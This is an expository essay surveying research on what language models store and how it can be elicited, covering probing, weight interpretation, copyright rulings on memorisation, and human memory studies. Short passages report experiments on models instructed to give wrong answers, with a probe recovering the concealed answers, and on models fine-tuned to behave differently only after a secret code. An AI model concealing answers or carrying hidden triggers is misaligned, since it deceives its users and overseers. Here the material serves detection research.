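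They tested the idea with invented algebraic systems that the models could not have seen before. Reinforcement learning used only single operations, and the test problems required two to five. Success rates on the longer problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the individual steps, at 0.69 to 0.96. This is good evidence for their mechanism, but whether an ability counts as "new" depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. A model with a success rate of 0.24% would probably fail 128 times in a row, yet it would have about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. The difference is hard to dismiss at 20 steps, where the untrained model would succeed about once in 30 billion attempts and the trained one about once in 1,250.

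Other studies also find that reinforcement learning can combine skills in new ways. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a game in which the player uses arithmetic on a given set of numbers to reach a target. Models trained by reinforcement learning could handle larger sets of numbers than those used in training, as well as solutions with new structures. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning taught models to combine stored facts with new information in the prompt, but only if they had already mastered each skill separately.

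That condition fits how the method works. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the attempts get the same mark, and the model has nothing to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can still bring previously unsolvable problems within reach. It proposes a sensible criterion for whether the boundary has moved, which is that the trained model solves problems the base model could not solve with the same large number of attempts.

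Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined where in a solution the gain from reinforcement learning arises. On 120 AIME problems, reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated solutions with the base model, but used the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain.

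This does not prove that the base model had 96% of the ability. The solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the trained model chose roughly 250 tokens in each. An AIME answer contains only about 10 bits, so 250 choices could easily steer the base model to an answer it would not otherwise have reached. As with an optimised prompt, the help is small relative to the output but not relative to the content in question.

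Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues is better evidence for elicitation. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", so they made the base model begin with that word and gave it no other help. Its score rose to 13.2%, an increase equal to 35% of the gain from training. A word that is the same for every problem can't contain the answers, so this part of the improvement must have come from abilities the base model already had.

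Sharpening the base model's probabilities, so that it favoured solutions that were already likely, gave no consistent improvement on AIME. When the researchers used the base model's first choice at the points of disagreement, the score reached only 14.7%. The trained model was therefore making some choices that the base model didn't favour, though the base model may still have been able to make them. With 256 attempts, the combined system solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model alone solved 61.4%, which fits the view that reinforcement learning had also suppressed some of the base model's solutions.

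On this evidence, reinforcement learning mostly makes existing skills more reliable, which can make long combinations of them practical for the first time. Whether the base model "had" such a combination depends on how many attempts one allows. The studies by Zhang and colleagues and in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the latter concludes that longer training can add some reasoning ability. Their results may not hold for the much larger training runs of leading AI companies.

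## Reading content from a model's internal states

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read another model's internal states. It does not change that model's weights or prompt, but the answer could also come from the probe's own training. This again casts doubt on premise 3 of the forward argument, that the procedure did not supply the output.

### How a probe works

To find out whether a model's internal states distinguish true statements from false ones, a researcher would:

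1. Collect statements and label each one true or false.
2. Run each statement through the model and record the internal state at one layer, usually at the last token. For Llama 2 7B this is a list $h$ of 4,096 numbers.
3. Train the probe on most of these lists. The simplest kind, a linear probe, learns a weight for each number and a constant $b$, and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

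4. Test the probe on statements it has not seen, preferably about other subjects.

Azaria and Mitchell published a well-known experiment of this kind in 2023, using a somewhat larger probe. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues repeated it in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) and got almost the same results. With Llama 2 7B, probes trained on five topics classified statements about a sixth with an average accuracy of 83% at the best layer.

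A score like this shows that a fairly simple rule can predict the labels from the internal states, but not that the states contain more information about the labels than the text did. The model computes its states from the text, and by a theorem of information theory, processing a text can't add information about its label. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, accept this but point out that the theorem assumes an observer who already knows exactly how texts and labels are related, and who would therefore not need a probe. A real probe learns from limited examples, so it measures how easy the model has made the information to extract.

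The standing objection to probes is that a large probe with enough training examples may learn the task itself, even from states that do little more than identify the words. Its score would then be weak evidence about the model.

### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the internal states of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They also trained probes to predict a random part of speech assigned to each word in the vocabulary. "Dog" might be labelled an adverb in every sentence, and "ran" a pronoun. ELMo could not have learned these invented labels, so the probe has to memorise which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real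 parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes have similar accuracy on the real labels, but the 1,000-unit probe learned the random labels nearly as well, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity, the gap between accuracy on real and random labels, can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that it makes individual words easier to recognise.

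Critics doubted that random labels make a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but always has the same random label in the control task. The control task is therefore best done by pure memorisation, unlike the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Its own method scored 74% on them, which made it look unselective, although other tests in the paper suggested otherwise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that low selectivity doesn't show whether the probe relied on the property in question or on something else.

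Researchers still use the idea, but they now tend to design the control around the shortcut they are worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which intermediate states of a reasoning model would let it recover the right answer. Earlier states let it do so more often, so a probe could have scored well just by recognising a state's position. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

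### Counting the bits a probe needs

A second remedy measures how much a probe has to learn as well as how often it is right. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how many bits it would take to send someone all the labels if that person already had the internal states. In one version, the sender and receiver train identical probes as the labels arrive, like Alice and Bob in the calculation of excess description length, except that Voita and Titov subtract nothing from the total. In the other, the sender also transmits the trained probe, and its size counts towards the total.

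They used ELMo and the same two tasks, with about 950,000 labels that would take roughly 5,000 kilobits to send without any learning. At the first layer, a probe scored 97.5% on the real labels and 91.9% on the random ones. Including the size of the probe, sending the real labels took about 85 kilobits and sending the random ones took about 470. Training the probes in stages gave similar totals of 96 and 515. The probe therefore had to learn more than five times as much for the random labels, even though the accuracies differed by less than six points.

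A probe for facts is less likely than a probe for grammar to learn the answers from its own training examples. Those examples can teach a probe what verbs look like, but examples about other novels can't teach it who wrote a particular novel. If the probe still picks out the right author, that information probably came from the model, unless the answer is easy to guess.

### Present, used and known

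A network may contain information that it does not use, just as a tree's rings hold a record of past rainfall that a botanist can read but the tree does not use. Information is present if a simple rule can read it from the network's internal states. The model uses the information if changing the relevant part of those states changes the output accordingly. The model knows it, in the sense defined earlier, if it can draw on it across different tasks. Even a very selective probe establishes only that the information is present.

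To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers intervene on its internal states while it runs. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) does this with multiple-choice questions, as part of a method for finding answers that a model conceals. Dingeto took the internal state at the end of each option and calculated the average difference between the right option's state and those of the wrong ones. This difference gives a direction, $w$, and the option whose state points furthest along it is the one the model seems to recognise as correct.

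This works fairly well as a probe. Dingeto instructed eight models to give wrong answers to questions they could answer, and the method still picked the right option 70% to 87% of the time. On questions the models didn't know, it was right only 28% to 40% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. This control suggests that the method doesn't supply the answers itself.

Dingeto then added a multiple of $w$ to the state $x$ at a wrong option:

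$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha w$$

Google's Gemma 2 9B chose that wrong option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% when random directions replaced $w$. Adding the direction that makes the model output the option's letter had no effect at the same position, so $w$ probably did not work just by making the model output "B". In Microsoft's Phi 4, the effect was smaller, at 12%.

This is good evidence that the direction influences the answer, which a probe score cannot show, but weaker evidence that the model normally uses this direction to answer. The intervention failed about four times in five, and adding a large list of numbers can push a network into states it never reaches by itself. A failed intervention would not have proved that the information was unused, since the model might hold a second copy elsewhere. The experiment also does not show knowledge in the full sense, which would require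 related answers to change too.

### Ranking an answer without producing it

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether models hold more facts than they express. They defined knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a question $q$ and some method of scoring answers, the degree of knowledge is

$$K_q = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

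A model knows the answer perfectly, relative to that method, if $K_q = 1$. The full definition averages over different wordings of the question, but the experiment used only one wording per question to limit costs.

A method for scoring candidate answers can be external or internal. External methods use only the model's output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tried three: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of generating "True" when the prompt asks whether the answer is correct. Their internal method was a linear probe on the model's state after it processes the question and a candidate answer. They define a model as having hidden knowledge if the internal method ranks answers significantly better than every external one.

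The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, chosen because the answers are hard to guess. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and had another language model grade them. They added the correct answer when it was missing, which happened for 64% of the questions, though sometimes the model had given it in other words. They trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones that the model answered correctly.

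The probe beat the best external method for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40%, but it varied from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Ranking answers by the probability of generating them got three pairs right, asking whether each answer was true got five, and the probe got all eight.

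For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in the samples. That figure drops to 7.2% when questions where the model gave the correct answer in other words are excluded. An answer that does not appear in 1,000 samples probably has a probability below 0.3% per attempt.

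These cases matter for the converse argument because a thousand failures would persuade most people that the model doesn't have the fact. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When Gekhman and colleagues added the missing correct answers to the samples, the same procedure reached 32.0%. The main obstacle was therefore often that the model didn't produce the right answer, which is why some researchers regard hidden knowledge as a problem of recall.

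However, ranking answers is easier than producing one. Someone who couldn't name a singer's record label might pick it from a list by ruling out the others. The wrong candidates were the model's own guesses, so they were presumably plausible, but elimination could still explain some of the 9%. Success by elimination would be evidence of related knowledge, but not necessarily of the particular fact.

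### Is hidden knowledge really hidden?

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most supposedly hidden knowledge is already visible in the output probabilities. They tested a small Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters on whether 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one about 96% of the time, while the probability of "yes" relative to "no" did so 89% of the time. "Yes" was always more probable than "no", even for invalid conclusions, but moving the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

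In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe had almost no advantage over the output probabilities. Villuri and colleagues also included a task in which the model had to track an ant's moves on a grid. On paths too long for the model to follow, the probe did little better than chance, so their method can give a negative result when the information is absent.

A shifted cut-off can't explain the main result of Gekhman and colleagues, because moving every score by the same amount doesn't change a ranking. They also compared the probe with the model's own judgement of whether each answer was true. A second finding by Villuri and colleagues is more of a concern. When models wrote their own answers, ten visible features of the text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. Such features seem unlikely to pick out the right spouse from a list of names, but Villuri and colleagues did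 not test this on factual questions like these.

Servedio and colleagues provide the other evidence against a strong truth signal. Some false statements in Azaria and Mitchell's data were absurd, such as one about zebras flying. When Servedio and colleagues replaced the false statements with ones plausible to the model, the best average probe accuracy for Llama 2 7B fell from 83% to 77%. On the models' own answers to trivia questions, average accuracy was about 55% to 59%, little better than guessing, even though the probes had been trained on answers of the same kind.

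This shows that a probe that works on artificial statements may be nearly useless for checking a model's own claims, but it doesn't directly contradict the results on hidden knowledge. Servedio and colleagues chose questions that the model got right about half the time, so its knowledge may have been unreliable. They also judged each answer separately, using the same cut-off for all questions. A probe could rank the answers to every question correctly and still fail this test if its scores were generally higher for some questions than for others.

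### Reading changes to the weights

Probes can find information only if the researcher runs the model on a text that brings that information into its internal states. Some researchers are therefore trying to read the weights themselves, or the changes fine-tuning makes to them, without having to guess which text to use.

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned thousands of versions of a model so that each kept mentioning a particular topic, such as basketball, but only after a secret code. They then trained an adapter that makes each version name its topic when asked. On 100 topics not used to train the adapter, the answers scored an average of 4.76 out of 5. Asking the same versions twenty ordinary questions, without the code or the adapter, gave a score of 1.38.

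The adapter was not trained on the versions with these topics, and the question contained no hint of them, so the topics must have come from the changed weights. But an adapter trained for this task was almost useless for describing versions fine-tuned on news stories, and vice versa. An adapter's failure outside the setting it was trained for is therefore not evidence about what the weights store.

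Chen, Lin and Shao (2026), in *Imprint Reader*, attempted a broader version. They trained a copy of Qwen3-14B to describe weight changes that had been added to its own weights. They kept only facts that the original model could not answer before fine-tuning and could answer afterwards, so the weight changes contained the information. They also included empty changes and random noise, and trained the copy to report nothing for these.

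On new changes, the reader gave a correct description at least once in 100 attempts for 16% of behaviours and 2% of facts. Some evidence suggests that it was reading the right change, since a correct description was about 13% more probable per token with that change than with another of the same type. But the reader missed 98% of facts that were known to be in the weights, so its failure to report a fact is almost no evidence that the fact is absent.

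### Language models as interpreters

A general-purpose language model with no special training can also serve as the reader. In 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, given the weights of small networks as text, could name the games the networks had learned to play. Correct answers like these may come partly from what the language model learned in training about common networks and datasets.

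Nazmus Sakib Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested this by giving Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. One had been trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten categories, and Claude identified the dataset with 90% confidence. Claude had found a real pattern in the last layer, which separated the four outputs for vehicles from the six for animals.

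Ahmed then renumbered the outputs, which did not change the network's accuracy. Claude used the weights to find the four vehicle outputs in their new positions, but it relied on background knowledge of the usual CIFAR-10 order to name them, so all nine pairs of categories it interpreted were wrong. It read "automobile" and "truck" as "deer" and "horse". Claude made the same mistake of supplying names from background knowledge with a network that classified satellite images with 99.6% accuracy. It described the network as a classifier of animal photographs and labeled the output for trees "frog".

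Most of these tests were single runs, and Claude had no tools for calculation. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the experiments by Takehi and colleagues with the same model, Claude Opus 5.5, and added more attempts, new networks and controls. Claude correctly identified all 10 untrained networks as untrained. It named the right Atari game in 14 of 20 attempts, though it never identified Ms. Pac-Man. It could tell from the weights which bytes of the console's memory a network relied on, but it knew what those bytes meant from published maps of the games' memory.

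Kundu also gave Claude the middle layers of three small language models, one trained on Python code, one on romanised Japanese and one on English. In all 15 runs, Claude found the component that copies repeated text and said that the training language was English. The language was correct only in the five runs on the English model, so testing that model alone would have given Claude a perfect score for identifying the language.

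Background knowledge was less of a problem when Claude had to say which of two models would agree with a user's wrong suggestions. The two models had the same architecture and had trained on the same questions, and Kundu labeled them at random. Claude chose correctly from the weights alone in all six runs, whereas GPT-6 Astra had failed in all four attempts in the original study. Kundu had also provided the model's vocabulary, which made it possible to see which words a component copied. However, there were only three pairs of models, and guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

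## How courts infer a stored copy from outputs

Courts deciding whether a model holds a copyrighted work usually have less evidence than researchers who can read its internal states. They see some outputs, learn how the developer trained the model, and infer from these whether it contains the work. As Lemley and Cooper explain, if the weights contain a copy in the legal sense, creating the model or downloading its weights to another server infringes copyright, even if nobody asks the model for the work. In the United States, the fair use defence might still excuse this. If the weights hold only information that the model could use to assemble the work, an output may infringe, but the model itself probably doesn't.

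It also matters where the training happened. Suno trained its music generator in the United States. The photo agency Getty Images dropped its claim about the training of Stability AI's image generator because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). But if the finished weights are themselves a copy, a German or English court can apply its own country's law once the weights are in that country.

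Four rulings bear on the question. None of the courts distinguishes between the five senses of "stored", so the third column is an interpretation.

| Ruling | Copy in the weights? | Closest sense of "stored" | Main point in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMA v OpenAI, Munich, November 2025 | Yes | Recovery | Whether probabilities can amount to a copy |
| Getty Images v Stability AI, London, November 2025 | No | Compression | Whether learning from copies makes the model a copy |
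| ANI v OpenAI, Delhi, July 2026 | Not established | Dependence | Premise 4: whether the system fetched the text from outside |
| GEMA v Suno, Munich, July 2026 | Yes | Recovery | Premise 3: whether the prompts supplied the music |

### Song lyrics in ChatGPT

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over nine German song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. The court reasoned that the models must have memorised the lyrics, since they were in the training data and ChatGPT reproduced them in response to simple prompts. According to Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law*, the court held that this memorisation was legally a reproduction even if the weights store the lyrics only as probability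 values.

The court defined memorisation as more than extracting information from the training data. The weights must "completely adopt" the data. The same chamber explained in the Suno case that this doesn't require a perfect copy. The weights only have to hold at least part of the work's content, as opposed to mere patterns and correlations. Morris and colleagues drew much the same line between memorisation and generalisation, but they had a reference model to measure where that line falls, while the court had to judge it from the outputs.

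The court also rejected OpenAI's defence under a German exception that allows developers to copy works in order to analyse them. PwC's *LG München* summarises the court's reasoning that analysis only extracts information, whereas a copy that stays in the model harms the owner's ability to exploit the work. The court therefore relied on the forward argument both to establish a copy and to reject this defence. OpenAI has appealed, and Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) listed the case as pending before the Munich Court of Appeals.

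### Six songs in Suno

The Suno judgment sets out the inference in much more detail. GEMA's staff and lawyers gave Suno the original lyrics, title and general style of six songs, including "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool", but no melody, harmony or rhythm. Suno produced music in which the judges recognised the originals. The Munich Regional Court I (2026) then argued as follows:

1. Suno had trained on all six songs, which it did not dispute.
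2. The prompts were simple and open-ended, and did not determine the music.
3. The songs were too long and complex, and the match too extensive, for chance to explain it.
4. Suno described no other plausible way in which the outputs could have come about.
5. The model had therefore memorised the songs.

This is nearly the forward argument, except that the court relied on Suno to propose another explanation instead of ruling out every alternative itself. That is a reasonable way to run a trial, since Suno knows far more about its system than GEMA does. But it provides weaker evidence about the weights, because a company may fail to offer an explanation for reasons unrelated to what its model stores.

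Suno objected to the second step, saying that the lyrics had shaped the rhythm, stress and melodic contour, so one should expect similar music. The court replied that the same words fit completely different tunes, tempos and harmonies. A stressed syllable usually falls on a strong beat, but the words don't fix any sequence of notes. This seems right, and it also shows why the choice of O matters. The prompts supplied all the words, but GEMA's claim in this case was about the music.

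As a control, someone could have entered the lyrics of comparable songs released after Suno's training and checked how often the output resembled the real tunes. If Suno is right that the words alone produce the similarity, it should appear about as often for these songs. The judgment mentions no such comparison, but it cites a study by Roh and colleagues, who got Suno to produce music close to the originals from nonsense words that imitated the sound and rhyme of the lyrics. The court took this as evidence that Suno is especially prone to memorisation. But without a control, the result also fits Suno's claim that the sound of the words narrows down the music.

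### Tries, capacity and file formats

GEMA entered the same prompt 176 times for the song "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 times for "Big in Japan", and between 4 and 14 times for each of the others. It then submitted the clearest match for each song. GEMA said that other attempts had also infringed, so the first success may have come before the 176th try. The court pointed out that repeating a prompt doesn't steer the model, because each run starts from the same probabilities.

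Choosing the best result also adds information. Suno makes two recordings per prompt, so 176 prompts yield 352, and picking one supplies at most about 8.5 bits. A random tune of 16 notes from a seven-note scale takes about 45 bits to specify. Real tunes are more predictable than random ones, and an imperfect match can still be recognisable, so the true margin is smaller than these numbers suggest, though probably still large for whole songs. The case is less clear for the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". It took only four prompts, but the court describes the chorus as essentially one two-bar motif with two variations.

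The court also said it didn't matter that GEMA had submitted only one output per song, because the core of the model is deterministic and randomness enters only when the system selects from its probabilities. Determinism doesn't add much support for the court's conclusion, since a deterministic network also assigns a fixed probability to songs that nobody has written. The better evidence is that the probability of these particular songs seems to have been far higher than one would expect without training on them.

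Suno came close to conceding this in the explanation it offered as an alternative to storage. It said that a training set can contain several versions of a work, which strengthens the statistical link between the work's lyrics and its music, so a prompt with those lyrics tends to produce similar music. But a link strong enough to reproduce a particular song is roughly what researchers mean by memorisation.

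Suno also argued that its weights did not have room for even 1% of its training data, and asked why they would hold these six songs. The court called the capacity argument irrelevant because GEMA had never claimed that the model stored everything, and said that GEMA didn't have to explain why the model would store these six. The court was right about capacity, because Suno had trained on millions of recordings, and even 0.1% of one million is 1,000 songs.

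Suno also objected that its processing discards detail, so the model can't hold an exact recording, and that nobody can point to the part of the model that holds a given song. The court answered the first objection by comparing the model with an MP3 file, which leaves out sounds that people can't hear but which EU law still treats as a reproduction. It answered the second by comparing the model with a progressive JPEG, an image file that loads in stages and has information about the picture spread throughout it.

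These comparisons show that a copy can be inexact and scattered, but they don't show that the weights contain a particular song. An MP3 file plays back the same recording every time, whereas Suno can set the same lyrics to many different tunes. The evidence that Suno stored these songs has to come from its outputs. The comparisons with file formats help only in deciding whether the law should call what it stored a copy.

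Suno asked for an expert to examine whether the model stored the works. The court refused, partly because it regarded the status of weights as a legal question. Whether weights count as a copy is a legal question, but an expert with access to the model could have measured whether they make a particular song unusually probable. The ruling was open to appeal when the court issued it.

### Stable Diffusion in London

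The High Court in London reached the opposite result about Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, but on a different question. Getty mainly argued that the model had been an infringing copy from the moment it was made. That argument depends on how Stability AI built the model, and would be the same even if Stable Diffusion had never produced a recognisable Getty photograph.

The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could be an infringing "article". But Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* explains that, in her view, the article must be or contain a reproduction, so it was not enough that Stability AI had copied the photographs while training the model. Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) quotes her conclusion that the weights were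 purely the product of learned patterns and features, and "have never contained or stored an infringing copy".

Under this reasoning, a model's weights aren't a copy of any one training image just because they would have been different without the training images. Lemley and Cooper report that American courts have similarly generally rejected claims that a model is a derivative work simply because a developer trained it on copyrighted works.

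The statement that the weights consist of learned patterns is weaker evidence that they hold no images. Llama's weights were also learned in training, and they hold most of a Harry Potter novel. Lemley and Cooper cite a 2023 study in which Carlini and colleagues extracted training images from Stable Diffusion itself. So one can't infer just from how such models learn that Stable Diffusion stored none of Getty's photographs, though the study doesn't show that it stored any.

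A model's file size doesn't establish whether it stores a copy of a particular image. In 2022, Stability AI's then chief executive, Emad Mostaque, described compressing 2 billion images into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. That is at most two bytes per image, so the file can't hold most of them, but it could hold some.

The London and Munich rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because the Munich court reasoned from specific outputs to specific works, while Getty asked the London court to treat the whole model as a copy because of its history. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal, according to The IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*, and the appeal appears to be pending. Tobitt reports that Getty argues an "infringing copy" need not involve an actual copy. Even a win for Getty might therefore not establish that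 the weights store its photographs.

### News articles and retrieval

ANI, an Indian news agency, claimed that OpenAI's models had memorised its articles, and offered ChatGPT's responses as proof. But the articles were newer than the models' training data, which ended in April 2022 for GPT-4 and April 2024 for GPT-4o. As BananaIP's *Fair dealing AI training Delhi High Court OpenAI injunction* explains, the Delhi High Court concluded that the models could not have memorised the articles in training and that ChatGPT had more likely retrieved them from outside sources.

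ANI had, in effect, tested only control texts, which can reveal retrieval but not memorisation, so premise 4 of the forward argument failed in this case. A better test would have used articles from before the cut-off dates, with retrieval switched off.

The ruling decided only whether to grant a temporary injunction, not whether the models hold any of ANI's articles. Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment* stresses that the claim about outputs failed on the evidence in this case, not under a general rule, and that memorisation remains an issue for trial. The court therefore did not infer from the outputs that the models hold none of the articles, although one could easily read the result that way.

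Retrieval is also central to *Like Company v Google*, which a Hungarian court referred to the EU's Court of Justice. The case is about a press publisher's articles and Google's Gemini chatbot. An Advocate General gives the court non-binding advice before it rules. In the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on 3 November, Szpunar considers the questions about training hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, because he sees no support for the assumption that Google trained Gemini on these articles. He thinks the chatbot presumably used them to answer users' questions, which would involve retrieval rather than training.

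Szpunar discusses training anyway, and warns that some of his views on it are provisional. He writes in a heading that using protected works for training involves acts of reproduction, and discusses "the trained model in itself" under it. The heading also covers training and the preparation for it, where developers clearly make copies. The heading is not a finding that Gemini's weights contain any particular article, and the case offers little basis for such a finding without evidence that the article was in the training data.

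### How easy does extraction have to be?

Lemley and Cooper predict that copyright law will take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They call this unsatisfying as policy but the most likely outcome under current law. It also differs from their technical view that memorised text is in the weights whether or not anyone can extract it.

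The difference can be large. Most of *The Da Vinci Code* counted as memorised, although the model would realistically output little of it. A functional test also makes the answer depend on the available tools, so weights that haven't changed could become a copy when someone publishes a better search method. That is odd as a claim about what the weights store, though it may be acceptable for a law concerned with what people can obtain.

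The Suno ruling gives the prediction a partial test. German law counts any physical fixation that can make a work perceptible, even indirectly, as a reproduction. This definition sets no limit on effort, and the court found a copy even for the song with 176 prompts. But it treated ease of access as decisive for a separate right, which covers making a work available to people at a time of their choosing. According to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*, that claim failed because a user who might need up to 176 identical prompts can't get the song whenever they like. (GEMA won on a related right to communicate works to the public.)

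This looks more like Lemley and Cooper's technical view than their prediction, since the copy existed even where access to it was unreliable. However, the court relied heavily on the prompts being simple, and pasting in lyrics a few dozen times is still fairly simple. A work that can be extracted only with an optimised prompt or a specialised search would be a clearer test, though the prompt might then have supplied part of the work.

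Suno says it has since added filters that reliably block copyrighted lyrics in prompts. GEMA replies that the filters affect only the output, not what the model has memorised. If the filters work, extraction through Suno's website is no longer straightforward, but the weights are unchanged. A court using the functional test would have to decide whether to apply it to the product or to the underlying model.

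No US court has yet ruled on whether a model contains a copy of a work it has memorised. The US Copyright Office argues that anything a model's weights contain is a fixed copy, because the weights are fixed in a tangible medium. Lemley and Cooper note that the Office cites no case in support. Under the Office's position, it would not matter how hard the work is to extract, but someone suing a developer would still first have to prove that the weights contain it, most likely from the model's outputs.

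## Stored facts that questions fail to bring out

The converse argument, that a model lacks a fact because it failed to produce it, assumes that the model would probably have produced the fact if it had stored it. That assumption can be false even when the question is fair and nobody has trained the model to conceal the answer. Similarly, a person may be unable to think of an actor's name over dinner and then remember it on the way home. Psychologists were studying such recall failures long before language models existed.

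### Available and accessible memories

Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, called a memory available if it is stored, and accessible if the person can retrieve it under the test conditions. To separate the two, they played recorded word lists to 929 high-school students. Each list had 12, 24 or 48 words and named a category before the one, two or four words that belonged to it, as in "weapons: bomb, cannon". The students heard their list once and had to remember the words, not the categories. Half of each class then wrote the words they could recall on sheets with only blank lines, and the other half used sheets that also listed the category names.

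The category names helped most with the list of 48 words from 48 different categories. Students given the names recalled about 35 words, and those without them recalled about 16. Both groups had heard the same recording without knowing how they would be tested, so on average they must have stored the same amount, and the difference in recall came from the test.

A category name might also help someone guess. In norms collected from other people, a category name alone brought a given word from these lists to mind between 5% and 8% of the time on average. A student who guessed at all 48 categories would have got about four words right at most, but the names added almost 20. In the terms of the forward argument, a category name is too weak a cue to supply the content, whereas a recognition test shows the student the word itself. Tulving and Pearlstone avoided testing recognition for that reason.

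All the students then took a second test with the category names. Those who had taken the first test without the names now recalled more words on eight of the nine lists, including words they had failed to produce a few minutes earlier. The names seem to have helped students recall categories they had missed. Once students had recalled at least one word from a category, they recalled 2.32 words from it on average, whether or not they were given its name.

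People's results differ even when they repeat the same test. Koriat (2000) describes a 1967 experiment in which Tulving tested people on one list three times in a row, and only about half of the words were recalled on all three tests.

### Why cues don't show that nothing is lost

The right cue can bring back some lost memories, but that doesn't show that memory keeps everything, or that every failure to recall is a failure to find the right cue. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield came to believe both after electrically stimulating patients' brains during surgery. According to Literary Hub's *Encoding, Storing, Retrieving*, some patients seemed to relive trivial moments, such as standing on a street corner, and Penfield took the triviality as a sign that the brain stores every experience permanently. When the psychologists Elizabeth and Geoffrey Loftus surveyed other psychologists, 84% said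 they believed the same, The Skeptic's Dictionary reports.

Loftus and Loftus argued against this belief in *On the permanence of stored information in the human brain* (1980). They pointed out that what people report under electrical stimulation, hypnosis or psychotherapy may not be a memory of a real event. If so, even the forward argument fails in these cases, because the procedure may have helped create the apparent memory.

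Even genuine recoveries of some memories don't show that the rest are still there. With the category names in front of them, Tulving and Pearlstone's students still missed about 13 of the 48 words. A better cue might have brought those words back, or they may have been gone, and Tulving and Pearlstone said explicitly that their results did not rule out real loss. The belief that nothing is ever lost is also very hard to test, since its defenders can blame any failure on the cue. It is still influential in a weaker form. In *Two case studies of very long-term retention*, Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues (2021) write that memory theorists usually attribute failures of long-term memory to retrieval, but they describe the support from case studies of extremely long retention as modest.

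The strong version can't be true of language models. Their training data contains hundreds of times more information than their weights can hold, so most of it must be lost.

### Biographies of invented people

Researchers who train their own language model can choose which facts to teach it and confirm that it has learned them. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) wrote six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave the person's date of birth, birth city, university, main subject, employer and city of work. A program chose the details at random (except that the city of work followed from the employer), so a model could not work out someone's university from general knowledge.

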